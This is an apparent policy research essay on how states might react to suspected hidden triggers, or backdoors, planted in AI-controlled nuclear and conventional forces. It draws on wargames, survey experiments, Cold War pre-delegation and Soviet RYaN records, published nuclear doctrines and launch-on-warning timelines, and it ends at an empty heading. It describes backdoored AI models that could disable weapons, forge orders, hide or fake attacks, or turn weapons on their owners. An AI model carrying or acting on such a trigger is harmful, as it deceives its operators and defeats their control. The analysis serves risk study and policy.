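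In the first survey, people who read about the automated system put the chance of a Russian nuclear attack 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read about the human-controlled threat. Of those who read about the automated system, 20% strongly opposed defying Russia, compared with 10.9% of the other group. The first survey included a sentence stressing that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. In the second survey, which omitted that sentence, respondents still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in willingness to defy Russia was no longer statistically significant.

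The politicians responded differently. They put the chance of a nuclear attack at almost the same level with automation (39.1%) as without (38.5%), yet they were about nine percentage points less likely to support defying Russia when the threat was automated. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system that nobody could bargain with, and may also have thought that backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

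This gives a state that suspects compromise another reason to automate, because announcing the change might make the trigger holder more cautious. The experiments are weaker evidence on whether the state would automate, since no participant had reason to doubt their own country's forces. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, include fear of an attack on the leadership and fear of losing a fast conventional war among the motives for automation. They call the effects on opinion "meaningful but modest" and expect most leaders to reject automated launch.

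The benefit could be smaller in the border crisis than in the surveys. In the surveys, Russia threatened nuclear war to protect a conquest, a threat many people would normally doubt. A suspecting state would usually be threatening to retaliate for an attack on itself, which is easier to believe even if no machine controls the launch. The trigger holder may also think it has compromised the launch software. If so, an announcement would not frighten it much, though the software could still launch by mistake.

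Leaders may not give that risk enough weight. The public in the first survey thought accidental use was over 13 percentage points more likely with automation. The politicians put the risk at 28.2% with automation and 26.3% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. Schwartz and Horowitz think politicians may have more faith than the public in the testing a government would do before switching on such a system. That faith would be misplaced if the system contained a trigger designed to go undetected in those tests.

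### When players' own AI goes wrong

In another wargame, players had an AI weapon of doubtful reliability and then learned that it had misfired. For *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth, Corso and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, who formed 48 teams advising the US president. In the game, Chinese militia boats are crowding an American aircraft carrier group near Taiwan. The Navy has a new AI system that coordinates the ships' defences and can choose targets and fire without human approval.

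The researchers told each team, at random, that the system had judged threats correctly in either 70–85% or 95–99% of tests. They also varied whether its crew had basic or extensive training. Each team recommended rules for using the system, such as letting the AI fire by itself or leaving the final decision to a person. Neither the stated accuracy nor the crew's training had a detectable effect on the teams' choices.

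In the next move, the president had used the system regardless of what the team had advised. A destroyer connected to it fired on the militia boats and caused significant casualties. Some teams then learned that China seemed ready to seize control of the waters and airspace around Taiwan, while others learned that it was calling for calm and that its boats had withdrawn. This difference did affect the teams' choices.

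Players thus responded more clearly to evidence about the rival's intentions than to evidence about their own AI. Leaders facing a hidden trigger might likewise focus on why the rival had planted it and give little thought to how likely it was to work.

That inference is tentative because 48 teams are too few to detect anything but a large effect. With 24 teams on each side of a comparison, accuracy would have had to change the share of teams making a given choice by roughly 40 percentage points for there to be a good chance of detecting the effect. An accuracy figure also differs from a warning of sabotage, because a system that is wrong in 5% of tests may fail at any time, whereas a trigger could make a sabotaged system fail exactly when the enemy attacks.

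The game also did not directly test whether players would stop trusting the system. The list of responses to the misfire had no option to switch the system off, though teams could have written that into their plans. The players also knew whose weapon had fired and at whom, but a government that suspected a trigger would first have to decide whether its rival had caused the shooting.

In autumn 2025, American congressional staff and China specialists played the Chinese side of a Taiwan crisis in a game at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Keating (2026), in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, describes playing a fictional Chinese general. An AI defence system helped bring the two countries to the brink of war, but this was scripted, so it does not show that the players' own choices would have led there. One participant's account also cannot show how other groups would have responded.

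Players in published games appear never to have been told that a rival had planted a trigger in their AI. The closest evidence comes from players who feared sabotage of an ordinary command system and from players whose AI failed without sabotage.

Language models could play such a game thousands of times, but their choices are weak evidence about human leaders. Lamparth and colleagues had three OpenAI models, all now old, simulate teams in the same Taiwan crisis. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the human teams did, while the more capable GPT-4o did so for only nine. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed. Describing them all as "strict pacifists" or "aggressive sociopaths" did not significantly change their choices, though such traits would very likely change those of a human cabinet.

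Newer models may imitate people better, but researchers would still need human results to check them against, and there are none for suspected sabotage of AI forces. The models' own behaviour is also hard to explain. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, and concluded that nobody knows what causes the models to escalate.

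## What governments did when they feared their forces could be disabled

The United States once delegated launch authority in real life, as players did in the wargame. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower feared that a Soviet attack might kill him or cut him off before he could give an order, so he told a few senior commanders in advance when they could use nuclear weapons without him. Later governments that feared for their nuclear command looked for earlier warning or tried to fix the weak points. The fear did not lead to a first strike in any of the well-documented cases.

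Most of these governments feared that bombs, jamming or faults would disable their forces, and only rarely feared a hidden trigger that a rival had already planted. The cases are still relevant to hidden triggers, because a leader who cannot get an order through has much the same problem whatever the cause. They are less relevant to a trigger inside the weapons.

### Eisenhower's advance orders

According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1956 that let air defence forces use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. He approved broader guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved orders for the commanders of US forces in Europe and the Atlantic, and for the head of Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the long-range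 nuclear bombers and missiles.

Eisenhower was uneasy about how far the authority to use nuclear weapons might spread. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr 2001) describes him tightening the drafts so that nobody could assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". He thought delegating to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out", though he accepted that the need for a fast response might require more delegation. At a meeting in December 1958, he insisted that senior commanders get his specific approval before passing the authority down, for example to the general in charge of the Seventh Army in Europe. Participants also discussed dispersing nuclear weapons so that field commanders could get at them more easily.

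In September 1964 McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum summarising the rules, which depended on what was under attack. Johnson had approved essentially the same instructions that March. The National Security Archive published the memorandum after a declassification appeal.

| Situation | What a senior commander could do |
|---|---|
| Bombers or submarines are about to attack the United States | Use nuclear weapons against them in the upper atmosphere or on the high seas, without consulting the president |
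| Soviet strategic forces have attacked the United States and nobody can reach the president | The head of SAC was to order an attack on Soviet territory |
| Soviet forces have attacked US forces overseas, and commanders cannot reach the president or must act at once to avert a catastrophic defeat | Use nuclear weapons against the attacking forces, but not against Soviet territory unless the United States was also under attack |

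In the last two situations, the commander first had to make every effort "consistent with the preservation of his command" to consult the president.

The order to SAC was early use in the sense of committing to force in advance, but it did not authorise a surprise attack on the Soviet Union. The order, part of which appears in the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC*, applied when a nuclear attack on the United States had occurred, as authenticated by procedures the president had approved, and SAC could not communicate with the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A disabling trigger in the communications network would have satisfied only the second condition. To set off retaliation without a real attack, a saboteur would also have had to feed SAC convincing reports of nuclear explosions. That makes the order much safer than the one written by the wargame team that told its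 commanders to retaliate for a "successful attack on our NC3".

The rules for Europe were looser. Burr points out that, apart from a reference to missiles, the instructions did not distinguish between nuclear and conventional attacks on American forces abroad. If Soviet-led armies had overrun US troops in West Germany with tanks and artillery, the American commander there could have used nuclear weapons first. Losing contact with Washington during a conventional war would therefore have cut him off from the one person who might have told him to wait. The border crisis is closer to this situation than to a surprise attack on the American mainland.

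### What happened to the orders in a crisis

John F. Kennedy inherited the instructions in January 1961. Bundy warned him that month that a commander facing "a substantial Russian military action" might start a nuclear war on his own initiative if he could not reach the president. But Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Berlin crisis of 1961–62 and the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Feaver and Geers add that during the Cuban crisis General Lauris Norstad, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, had prior authority to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union attacked Western Europe.

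No commander used the authority in either crisis. That is only mildly reassuring about the officers, because the conditions in the orders never arose. The president remained alive and in contact, and Soviet forces did not attack the United States or its troops in Europe. Neither crisis tested how a commander would behave after losing contact with Washington.

There was some reason to worry that a commander might strike first. General Curtis LeMay, who ran Strategic Air Command for much of the 1950s, had argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed that he had this authority in practice. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw the Russians massing their planes for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. Eisenhower's instructions required an attack to have already happened, while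 LeMay was describing preemption based on his own reading of the evidence.

LeMay resembles the mission-minded commander that Davis worried about. His statement also shows how pre-delegation can lead to preemption, since a government may delegate only the authority to retaliate but give it to someone who would not wait for an attack. There is no evidence that LeMay or his successor came close to striking first, and his statement was a boast to a commission, not an order to bomber crews.

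Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, was more worried about an honest mistake. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might confuse an accidental launch or explosion with an all-out attack. He concluded that pre-delegation was "not in the US interest" and that only the president should decide to launch in response to an apparent nuclear attack. The National Security Archive suggests that the Cuban crisis may have influenced him, since the Air Force had made the mistake of test-firing a long-range missile during the crisis. The same problem would be worse for a government that suspected a hidden trigger, because its commanders would already expect sabotage and might mistake an accident for it.

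But in March 1964 McNamara recommended that Johnson approve the updated instructions. He may have changed his mind or been overruled, but the president could still be killed before giving an order. Governments may adopt such measures easily and then struggle to give them up.

The orders also grew cruder than any decision a president would be likely to make. If the president was dead or missing, a plan named Project Furtherance called in some circumstances for "a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China". In October 1968 Johnson's advisers recommended changes that would let commanders respond to one country without attacking the other, and would keep the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. Until then, by Feaver and Geers's account, the United States could have destroyed China for an attack that the Soviet Union had launched. This is a serious danger of committing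 to force in advance, even if generals obey their orders, because the orders have to cover events that their drafters can only guess at.

In 1976 the United States reportedly planned to revoke at least some of the pre-delegated authority. But the National Security Archive cites work by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer and analyst of nuclear command, indicating that pre-delegation continued until at least the late 1980s. Whether any of it is still in effect is secret.

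Several wargame teams wanted to announce their delegated authority so that the rival would lose confidence in its exploit. The United States kept its actual delegation of nuclear authority secret. Eisenhower said only six or seven top commanders would read the instructions, and they would have to certify that they had shown them to nobody else. John Foster Dulles, his secretary of state, feared that allies who heard of the instructions would try to restrict American nuclear weapons or expel American forces. During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson publicly denied that any such authority existed. By keeping the delegation secret, the United States accepted the extra danger of an unauthorised launch and gave up much of the deterrent value, though Soviet leaders may have guessed that such an arrangement existed.

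### Soviet fears of a decapitating strike

By the early 1980s Soviet leaders had a similar fear, that NATO might "decapitate" the country with a surprise nuclear strike, destroying its leaders and command system before they could respond. The new American Pershing II missiles, due to arrive in western Europe in November 1983, made such a strike more plausible because they could reach their targets so quickly. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, uses East German files to reconstruct the main Soviet response, an intelligence programme called Project RYaN, from the Russian words for a nuclear missile attack.

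In May 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, launched RYaN, a programme to watch for signs that the West was preparing to strike. It created 300 posts for the work. Officers monitored the stocks held in blood banks, sudden moves by officials and their families, and activity in the White House car park, among other signs. The list eventually ran to 292 indicators, and the East German service reported in 1986 that it could cover 226 of them to some degree.

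Soviet leaders had good reason to worry about their command and warning systems, though not to think that an attack was coming. A study published by the CIA (1997) reports that American-led naval and air operations near the Soviet Union used sophisticated concealment and deception to get past Soviet early warning. Soviet leaders were partly reacting to these operations. A government whose sensors have missed aircraft or ships has some reason to doubt them when they detect nothing.

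CANOPY WING was a reported American programme to disrupt Soviet command. Gartzke and Lindsay describe documents that an East German intelligence officer obtained, allegedly from a source in NATO. The documents listed microscopic carbon fibres that would short-circuit communications and weapons, precision attacks on command bunkers, and electronic jamming just before an attack, "thereby rendering a counterattack impossible". Computer-simulated voices would replace genuine orders to Soviet aircraft and submarines with false ones.

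The jamming would have acted as a disabling trigger, and the false voices come close to a turning trigger because they would have made Soviet forces obey the enemy. Gartzke and Lindsay think the programme was probably meant to support a preemptive NATO strike, since blocking communications for a while would achieve little unless something else destroyed the missiles in the meantime. They also call the details sketchy. The evidence is a second-hand description of stolen papers, so it illustrates what planners had in mind better than it proves that the United States could have done it. RYaN is much better evidence of how Moscow behaved.

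The Soviet response may have been less frantic than RYaN's long list suggests. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB and soon the Soviet leader, told the East German security minister that the United States was preparing for war but was "not willing to start a war". He added that he might be wrong. At a Politburo meeting two years later, Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko said he thought the Americans would not dare use nuclear missiles without enough reason, and that their allies would also hold them back. Schaefer and colleagues contrast these private remarks with public statements that made the world sound close to a holocaust.

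Soviet leaders seem to have feared what an attack would do to their command far more than they expected one in the next few days. In the earlier example of a ruinous war, a state that suspected its forces were compromised would strike only if it thought war was almost certain. Andropov and Gromyko were far from that certain. Even if the use-it-or-lose-it argument is right, we would therefore expect no Soviet first strike, so the absence of one does little to refute it.

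RYaN might nevertheless have made a strike more likely. The KGB wrote in cables that Soviet forces needed timely warning to take "retaliatory measures". Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer and one of the three writers, thinks the logic of the alert pointed to preemption instead, because a state that plans to absorb an attack before retaliating does not need to learn of the decision to launch it. His inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since early warning would also have let the leaders take shelter, disperse their forces and raise alert levels. A country that feared decapitation would have wanted to do all three.

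Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, also described "a vicious circle" in the programme, in which Moscow required officers abroad to report alarming information even if they doubted it, then became alarmed by the reports and asked for more. Schelling's reciprocal fear requires two governments that react to each other, but here alarm could grow within one government without any action by the other side. A state that ordered all its units to report possible signs of a hidden trigger could easily produce the same effect, because most of the reports would be of glitches but together they would look like an enemy campaign.

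In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a deputy director of KGB foreign intelligence, told Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, that they needed to make RYaN's indicators more precise and avoid being deceived by them. Wolf wanted constant checks on whether events "actually constitute a crisis or not". Nate Jones, another of the writers, believes both men worried that a false warning could lead Soviet nuclear forces to act preemptively. But RYaN kept producing monthly reports until April 1989, when the fear behind it had largely passed.

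Soviet officials also considered answering the threat with a leak, a response that rarely appears in theories of early use. Sergei Tarasenko, an adviser to the deputy foreign minister Georgy Kornienko, later described a KGB paper which reported that the United States might attack Soviet command centres and could destroy the whole system by incapacitating them. His group had to suggest a political response rather than a physical one. It proposed leaking that Moscow knew about the American plans and was not afraid, because it had taken the necessary measures. A state that suspects a hidden trigger in its AI forces could do the same. Such a leak takes little effort, does not threaten anyone, and might make the trigger's holder doubt that it still works. But it might also persuade the holder to use the trigger before the state finishes its repairs.

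The Soviet "Dead Hand" would have addressed the same fear of decapitation through automation. Feaver and Geers mention it when they warn that pre-delegation could make nuclear retaliation partly automatic. The system closely fits that fear, but this alone does not prove which fears led Moscow to build it or show whether Soviet leaders worried about sabotage of the machinery itself.

### Flaws that the United States found in its own systems

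American officials had received the kind of reports that Carter feared might push a superpower towards a first strike. In 1979 a Strategic Air Command task group called the warning and communications systems "fragile" and vulnerable to jamming, sabotage and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion, according to an official history quoted by Gartzke and Lindsay. Two years later a Pentagon review found that the country could not be sure its leaders would survive a surprise attack or stay connected to their nuclear forces.

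These reports were stronger evidence than anything the engineers in the border crisis have. The government was describing its own equipment and had no obvious reason to exaggerate to itself, except perhaps to win funding. The United States then spent billions of dollars on better command, communications, intelligence and early warning. If Blair is right, it also kept some pre-delegation in place. Nobody has shown that the reports moved it closer to a first strike, although American planners had other reasons for wanting weapons that could destroy Soviet missiles.

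The scare over hacking soon afterwards led to the same kind of response. In 1983 President Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames*, a film in which a teenager breaks into the computers of the North American Aerospace Defense Command and nearly starts a nuclear war. He allegedly asked his staff whether it could really happen, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs told him the problem was much worse than he thought. Reagan ordered a series of reviews, which led to a secret directive on the security of government computers and telecommunications.

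A closer parallel to a hidden trigger came in the 1990s. *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (Futter, 2016) reports the discovery of a backdoor into the naval broadcast system that carried nuclear launch orders. The danger was mostly of unauthorized use, since an intruder might have tried to send a false order. The same flaw might have terrified officials during the Cuban Missile Crisis, but by this time the Soviet Union had collapsed, or was about to, and Washington had little reason to expect a nuclear attack, so they could treat it as a security problem.

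American officials have since said openly that rivals may be inside the system. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, warned that it might be impossible to defend US nuclear systems fully against future cyber threats. Two years later James Cartwright, a retired general who had headed US Strategic Command, said it was "reasonable to believe" that the threat had already extended into nuclear command and control. This closely resembles the suspicion in the border crisis, although here there was no border confrontation between troops. The Pentagon strengthened its defences and set up teams of its own hackers to look for weaknesses. It also planned to move nuclear command onto "internet like networks", which Futter thinks would make it easier to attack.

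In October 2010, as Futter mentions, the US Air Force lost control of 50 of its Minuteman missiles at Warren, a base in Wyoming. To the crews, this would at first have looked much like the work of a disabling trigger. The United States did not fire its other missiles before they could fail too, but nobody would have expected it to, because there was no crisis, no rival was threatening to attack, and the rest of the arsenal was still available.

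According to Futter, Blair argued that terrorists or other unauthorised people might have been able to exploit the loss of control to cause a launch. This worry is almost the opposite of "use it or lose it". A fault that stops the proper commanders from controlling a weapon may not stop others. Officials who saw the outage only as a loss of firepower would have missed this risk, and would have focused on ensuring that weapons always work when ordered rather than that they are never used without authorisation.

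Futter believes that the United States and Russia, and China to a lesser extent, tend to put the ability to use their weapons ahead of protection against someone else using them. If so, a nuclear state that suspected a disabling trigger would probably loosen its safeguards, as Eisenhower did in response to the threat of losing Washington. Suspecting a turning trigger ought to lead it to tighten them, but these cases offer no clear example of a government that had to respond to one.

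### Why the absence of a first strike proves so little

The historical record partly supports what the wargame suggested. Eisenhower delegated authority to use nuclear weapons, and his officials discussed dispersal. The Soviet Union had a system for assured retaliation and tried to get earlier warning. But when American officials learned of weaknesses in their own networks, they mostly paid for repairs and better defences rather than turning to delegation or automation, and repairs are possible only when there is time.

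No nuclear first strike followed in any of the five main episodes: Eisenhower's fears, the Soviet alarm of the 1980s, the American reviews of 1979 and 1981, the naval backdoor, and the failure at Warren. Even if the episodes were independent and similar, zero strikes in five episodes would be compatible with a true rate of about 45%. They are not, since four come from one country and only the first included acute crises in which leaders might have expected war at any moment.

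The Cold War record also has a survivorship bias that more archival research can't fix. Historians would find no case of suspicion leading to all-out nuclear war whether the risk had been 1% or 30%, because such a war would have left few historians and perhaps no archives. The bias is weaker for smaller attacks, because plenty of people would have survived to record it if a frightened government had fired one or two nuclear weapons to warn off an enemy. The record is therefore somewhat better evidence against limited nuclear use than against all-out preemption, even though Acton considers limited use the likelier response.

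Secrecy also distorts the record, because a government can hide delegation for decades but not a nuclear attack. Historians did not learn of Eisenhower's instructions until the early 1980s, and the Pentagon resisted releasing the details for nearly two decades after that. Johnson's public denial of delegation in 1964 was false. Most of the East German foreign intelligence files that might have supported a fuller account of RYaN disappeared on the eve of German unification. Pre-delegation is therefore probably more common than the known cases suggest, and a government's denial is weak evidence that it has not delegated.

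Decisions that came close to early use are even harder to find than secret orders. A leader who considered a first strike and decided against it might leave no document, or one that stays classified. But the record also omits many routine cases, because officials who suspected a fault, checked the equipment and found a loose cable had no reason to tell anyone. If historians could count those routine cases, the share of suspicions that led to any dangerous response would fall.

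The two superpowers are also a poor guide to how smaller or weaker states would act. The National Security Archive observes that the solid-fuelled Minuteman, which could launch in seconds while older missiles took up to 15 minutes, kept preemption in the minds of American policymakers. But preemption became less practical once the Soviet Union had its own long-range missiles and missile submarines. After that, neither side had much reason to strike first out of fear for its command system, because the other could still do terrible damage in return. A state facing a rival with a few dozen missiles at known bases might see more to gain from striking first.

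All five episodes also involved nuclear forces, whereas the earlier calculations suggested that an early strike was more likely with conventional forces. A government might respond to doubts about its missile command by forming a committee and spending heavily, yet still launch an air attack because it feared that its air defences would soon fail.

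## What nuclear doctrines say about disabled or threatened command systems

Eisenhower kept his advance orders secret, but several nuclear-armed states now publish conditions under which they might use nuclear weapons. North Korea, Russia and the United States have all threatened nuclear use in response to attacks on their command systems, in terms broad enough to include cyberattacks. China promises never to use nuclear weapons first, though it is building the means to launch on warning. If a hidden trigger caused a state's AI forces to fail, officials would have to decide that the failure was an attack before most of these conditions applied.

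### North Korea's automatic strike

North Korea's September 2022 law on its nuclear forces gives the country's leader, Kim Jong Un, sole authority over nuclear use, with one exception. According to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, if the command system "is placed in danger owing to an attack by hostile forces", a nuclear strike is to follow "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. "Automatically" could mean that a machine launches the strike or that officers do so under standing orders.

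North Korea's law also allows preemptive nuclear use. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* lists, among the conditions for use, an attack on the nuclear command body that "has been carried out or is imminent".

The automatic clause comes closer than almost any other published rule to turning a suspicion directly into a launch. It requires an attack by hostile forces, so it would not apply if a launch network just went quiet. But it does not require an explosion or any damage, so officers who believed that a rival had planted a trigger could argue that the rival had already attacked and that the command system was in danger, even while it still worked.

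North Korea revised its constitution in March 2026. South Korea released a copy in May, and North Korea posted the full text online in November (Reddy 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim’s expanded powers*). Under Article 89, Kim commands the nuclear forces and may "delegate authority to use nuclear forces to the state nuclear command organization". That translation comes from the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026), which treats the clause as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) argues instead that the article probably makes public a wartime plan that had existed for years and was already in the 2022 law. It also takes the delegated authority to cover only a counterstrike, but the translated wording has no such limit.

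Kim seems to fear bombs rather than software. The News International's *North Korea will fire nuclear weapon if Kim is killed* quotes Andrei Lankov, a historian in Seoul, who calls Iran "the wake-up call" because American and Israeli attacks had killed much of its leadership so quickly. Delegating to a central organisation would help if Kim died, but would help less if that organisation then lost contact with the launchers. The Institute for the Study of War expects lost contact to be a growing problem as North Korea moves its missiles to remote areas.

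### Russia and the United States

President Vladimir Putin approved Russia's current nuclear deterrence principles on 19 November 2024. The Foreign Ministry's text of them, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), lists five conditions under which Russia could use nuclear weapons. One is an adversary's actions "affecting elements of critically important state or military infrastructure" whose loss would disrupt a nuclear response.

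A cyberattack is an action, so the condition covers one against infrastructure whose loss would disrupt the response, even if that infrastructure keeps working. If Russian engineers found a foreign trigger in a launch network, Moscow could claim that the condition was met although the trigger had not yet fired. An unexplained failure would not be enough, because Russia could not point to an adversary's action. The drafters were probably thinking mainly of physical attacks, since the document's ten categories of military risk include missile defences and large exercises near the border but not cyber operations.

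Russia also allows itself to launch on warning, after "receipt of reliable data" that ballistic missiles are on their way. The document contains no test of reliability, which a state with suspect sensors would need. None of the five conditions covers a nuclear attack that Russia only expects, so the public text does not provide for preempting one. It also does not provide for pre-delegation, since the president alone makes the decision. It does not mention Perimeter, the "Dead Hand" system. All five conditions leave the president free not to use nuclear weapons, unlike North Korea's automatic clause.

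The first Trump administration's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review similarly warned that the United States might use nuclear weapons after a significant non-nuclear attack on American or allied nuclear forces, their command and control, or their warning systems. The Biden administration's 2022 review referred more vaguely to a narrow range of high-consequence attacks that nuclear weapons help to deter. Either version could cover a trigger that had disabled the command system, if Washington knew who had activated it, but neither would cover a silent fault. The United States can also launch while under attack, and it does not disclose whether any commander still has advance authority to use nuclear weapons.

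### China's early warning counterstrike

China repeated its no-first-use policy in a November 2025 white paper, as Zhang (2026) notes in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. As written, the policy rules out preemption and any nuclear response to a cyberattack, so it would not justify a launch after either a silent failure or proven sabotage.

China is working towards what the Pentagon calls an early warning counterstrike, a form of launch on warning. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) describes new infrared satellites, large radars that can confirm the satellites' detections, and a December 2024 exercise in which China fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession. China has probably loaded more than 100 of its new silos with missiles meant for this kind of counterstrike.

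Launching on warning is compatible with no first use only if the warning is true. If sabotaged sensors reported an attack that was not happening, China could use nuclear weapons first while believing it was retaliating.

Zhang attributes the build-up mainly to concern that American counterforce weapons and missile defences could leave China unable to strike back. This is some evidence that a state that doubts its ability to retaliate will move towards launch on warning. But China fears missiles rather than hidden triggers in its own forces, and it has also responded by building more weapons and fielding mobile and submarine-launched missiles.

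India's official summary of its doctrine, issued in January 2003, combines no first use with a promise of massive retaliation, but allows a nuclear response to a major chemical or biological attack. The government also approved alternate chains of command for retaliation, which would help if the prime minister were cut off, but it published nothing about who would take over or when. Pakistan has no comparable public doctrine and keeps the option of first use, so it is impossible to say whether a disabled command system would meet its conditions for nuclear use.

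### Launch on warning, minute by minute

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to reach its target, by Carter's figures. The timetable below shows how a government might use those minutes. The U.S. Department of Defense reports that China's satellites can detect a launch within 90 seconds and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. The later times in the timetable are rough estimates and would differ between countries.

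| Step | What happens | Minutes after the enemy launches |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites see the heat of the rockets | 0–2 |
| Assessment | The alert arrives, radars pick up the warheads and officers judge whether the attack is real | 2–12 |
| Decision | The leader hears the options and chooses | 12–22 |
| Order | Staff authenticate the order and send it to the crews | 22–25 |
| Launch | Crews fire the missiles, which have to get clear before the warheads land | 25–28 |

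A missile launched from a submarine near the coast arrives in 10 minutes. The alert takes four minutes, and the order and launch take another six, which leaves no time to assess the warning or make a decision.

If a rival has a disabling trigger in a state's missiles or in the link that carries launch orders, launching on warning works only if the rival activates the trigger too late to stop the launch. The rival has no reason to wait that long, because it can activate the trigger when it launches its own missiles, or earlier. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, texts associated with China's military recommend using cyber operations against an enemy's command networks and weapons early in a conflict, which could be days before any nuclear launch. A government that had planned to launch on warning would then see the attack coming and find that its missiles did not respond.

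The posture helps against a trigger that its holder cannot activate early. For example, a radar model might ignore incoming warheads that produce a particular pattern, which the radars would not detect until about ten minutes into the attack. A government that launched on satellite data alone could act before then, but without radar as a second source of evidence, it would be more likely to launch because of a satellite error.

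The launch-on-warning timetable has two minutes to spare, so a trigger that delayed the order by even five minutes would make the launch too late unless the leader had decided quickly. That delay would matter little to a state that planned to retaliate after the attack. A government that adopts launch on warning to guard against a hidden trigger therefore becomes vulnerable to triggers that would otherwise be too weak to matter.

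Ordering a launch earlier does not help if the weapon is already broken. The U.S. Department of Defense mentions malfunctioning lids on Chinese missile silos, which it attributes to corruption in procurement. If a silo's lid won't open, its missile cannot be launched either before or after an attack.

### When the warning system is the suspect

Even a slight suspicion about the sensors greatly weakens a warning. Suppose leaders in the border crisis put the chance of a nuclear attack tonight at 1%. Their sensors would certainly show a real attack, and they show a convincing false one on only 1 in 10,000 quiet nights. If the screens show an attack, it is about 99% likely to be real. But if the leaders also think there is a 1% chance that someone will use a hidden trigger tonight to create a false attack, the same warning is only about 50% likely to be real.

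A leader who took the suspicion seriously would hesitate, which would make launch on warning much less useful. Ignoring the suspicion would carry roughly even odds of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

A rival would seldom want to make a state's warning systems show a false attack, since the state might respond with real missiles. A third party that wanted a war between the two states might do so. The rival has a better reason to hide a real attack, which would leave the state with no warning to launch on. Leaders who feared this would not be reassured when their warning systems showed no attack. They might rely more on intelligence about the rival's plans, which is the usual basis for preemption, or decide to act on weaker signals.

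### What pre-delegation can and cannot get round

Pre-delegation lets commanders use nuclear weapons even if a trigger blocks their leader's orders, but it doesn't help if the trigger is inside the weapon. It also reduces the pressure to act quickly, since a leader who expects commanders to retaliate can wait. But if the leader and the commanders use the same compromised AI model to sort warning data, they will all see the same false picture.

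The table compares the two measures by what the trigger does.

| What the trigger does | Launch on warning | Pre-delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Hides a real attack | No help, because nobody orders a launch | May help surviving commanders retaliate once warheads land |
| Shows a false attack | Makes a mistaken launch more likely | Lets more people act on the mistake |
| Blocks orders | Helps only if the order gets out first | Helps |
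| Sends false orders | No help | Gives crews more apparently valid sources of orders |
| Stops the weapon | Helps only if the weapon launches first | No help |
| Turns the weapon on its own side | No help, and a launch may set it off | No help, and leaders may find it harder to ground the force |

Neither measure is a general remedy. Pre-delegation clearly helps in one row of the table, and launch on warning helps in two if the trigger holder is slow. Both do particularly badly against triggers that create false information or turn weapons against their owner, so a government that could not rule out such triggers would have a strong reason to avoid both measures.

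### Promises of human control

President Joe Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. They agreed only on the principle, and did not define control or set up a way to check compliance. The U.S. Department of Defense describes the agreement as the exception to China's general unwillingness to discuss ways of reducing nuclear risk.

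The following month, Congress used the US defence authorisation law for 2025 to make it national policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the working of the weapons, the validation of messages from command authorities, and the need for positive human action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. This policy comes closer to addressing hidden triggers than the Lima statement does, because a trigger could forge a message or disable a weapon while a human remained formally in charge. But it does not specify how the Pentagon should test for such a trigger.

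Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's statement on 20 November that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would extend well beyond nuclear weapons and might cover air defences, where AI is more common. "Involved" is weaker than "control", since it would include an officer who takes two seconds to approve a target.

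Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the White House said the two leaders had agreed to use instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.) China's account of the meeting did include the broader aim of keeping the two countries' AI "always under human control", as quoted in Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding would work. A binding text does not look close either, as Trump had rejected global AI regulation by the day before Bessent spoke, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as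 Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Even a firm promise of human control would rule out only automated launch. A human could still launch on warning, delegate authority to another human or order a first strike, which are the three main forms of early use. The promise also would not stop a compromised model from shaping what the human sees. Neither North Korea nor Russia is a party to these understandings.

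### How far to believe a published doctrine

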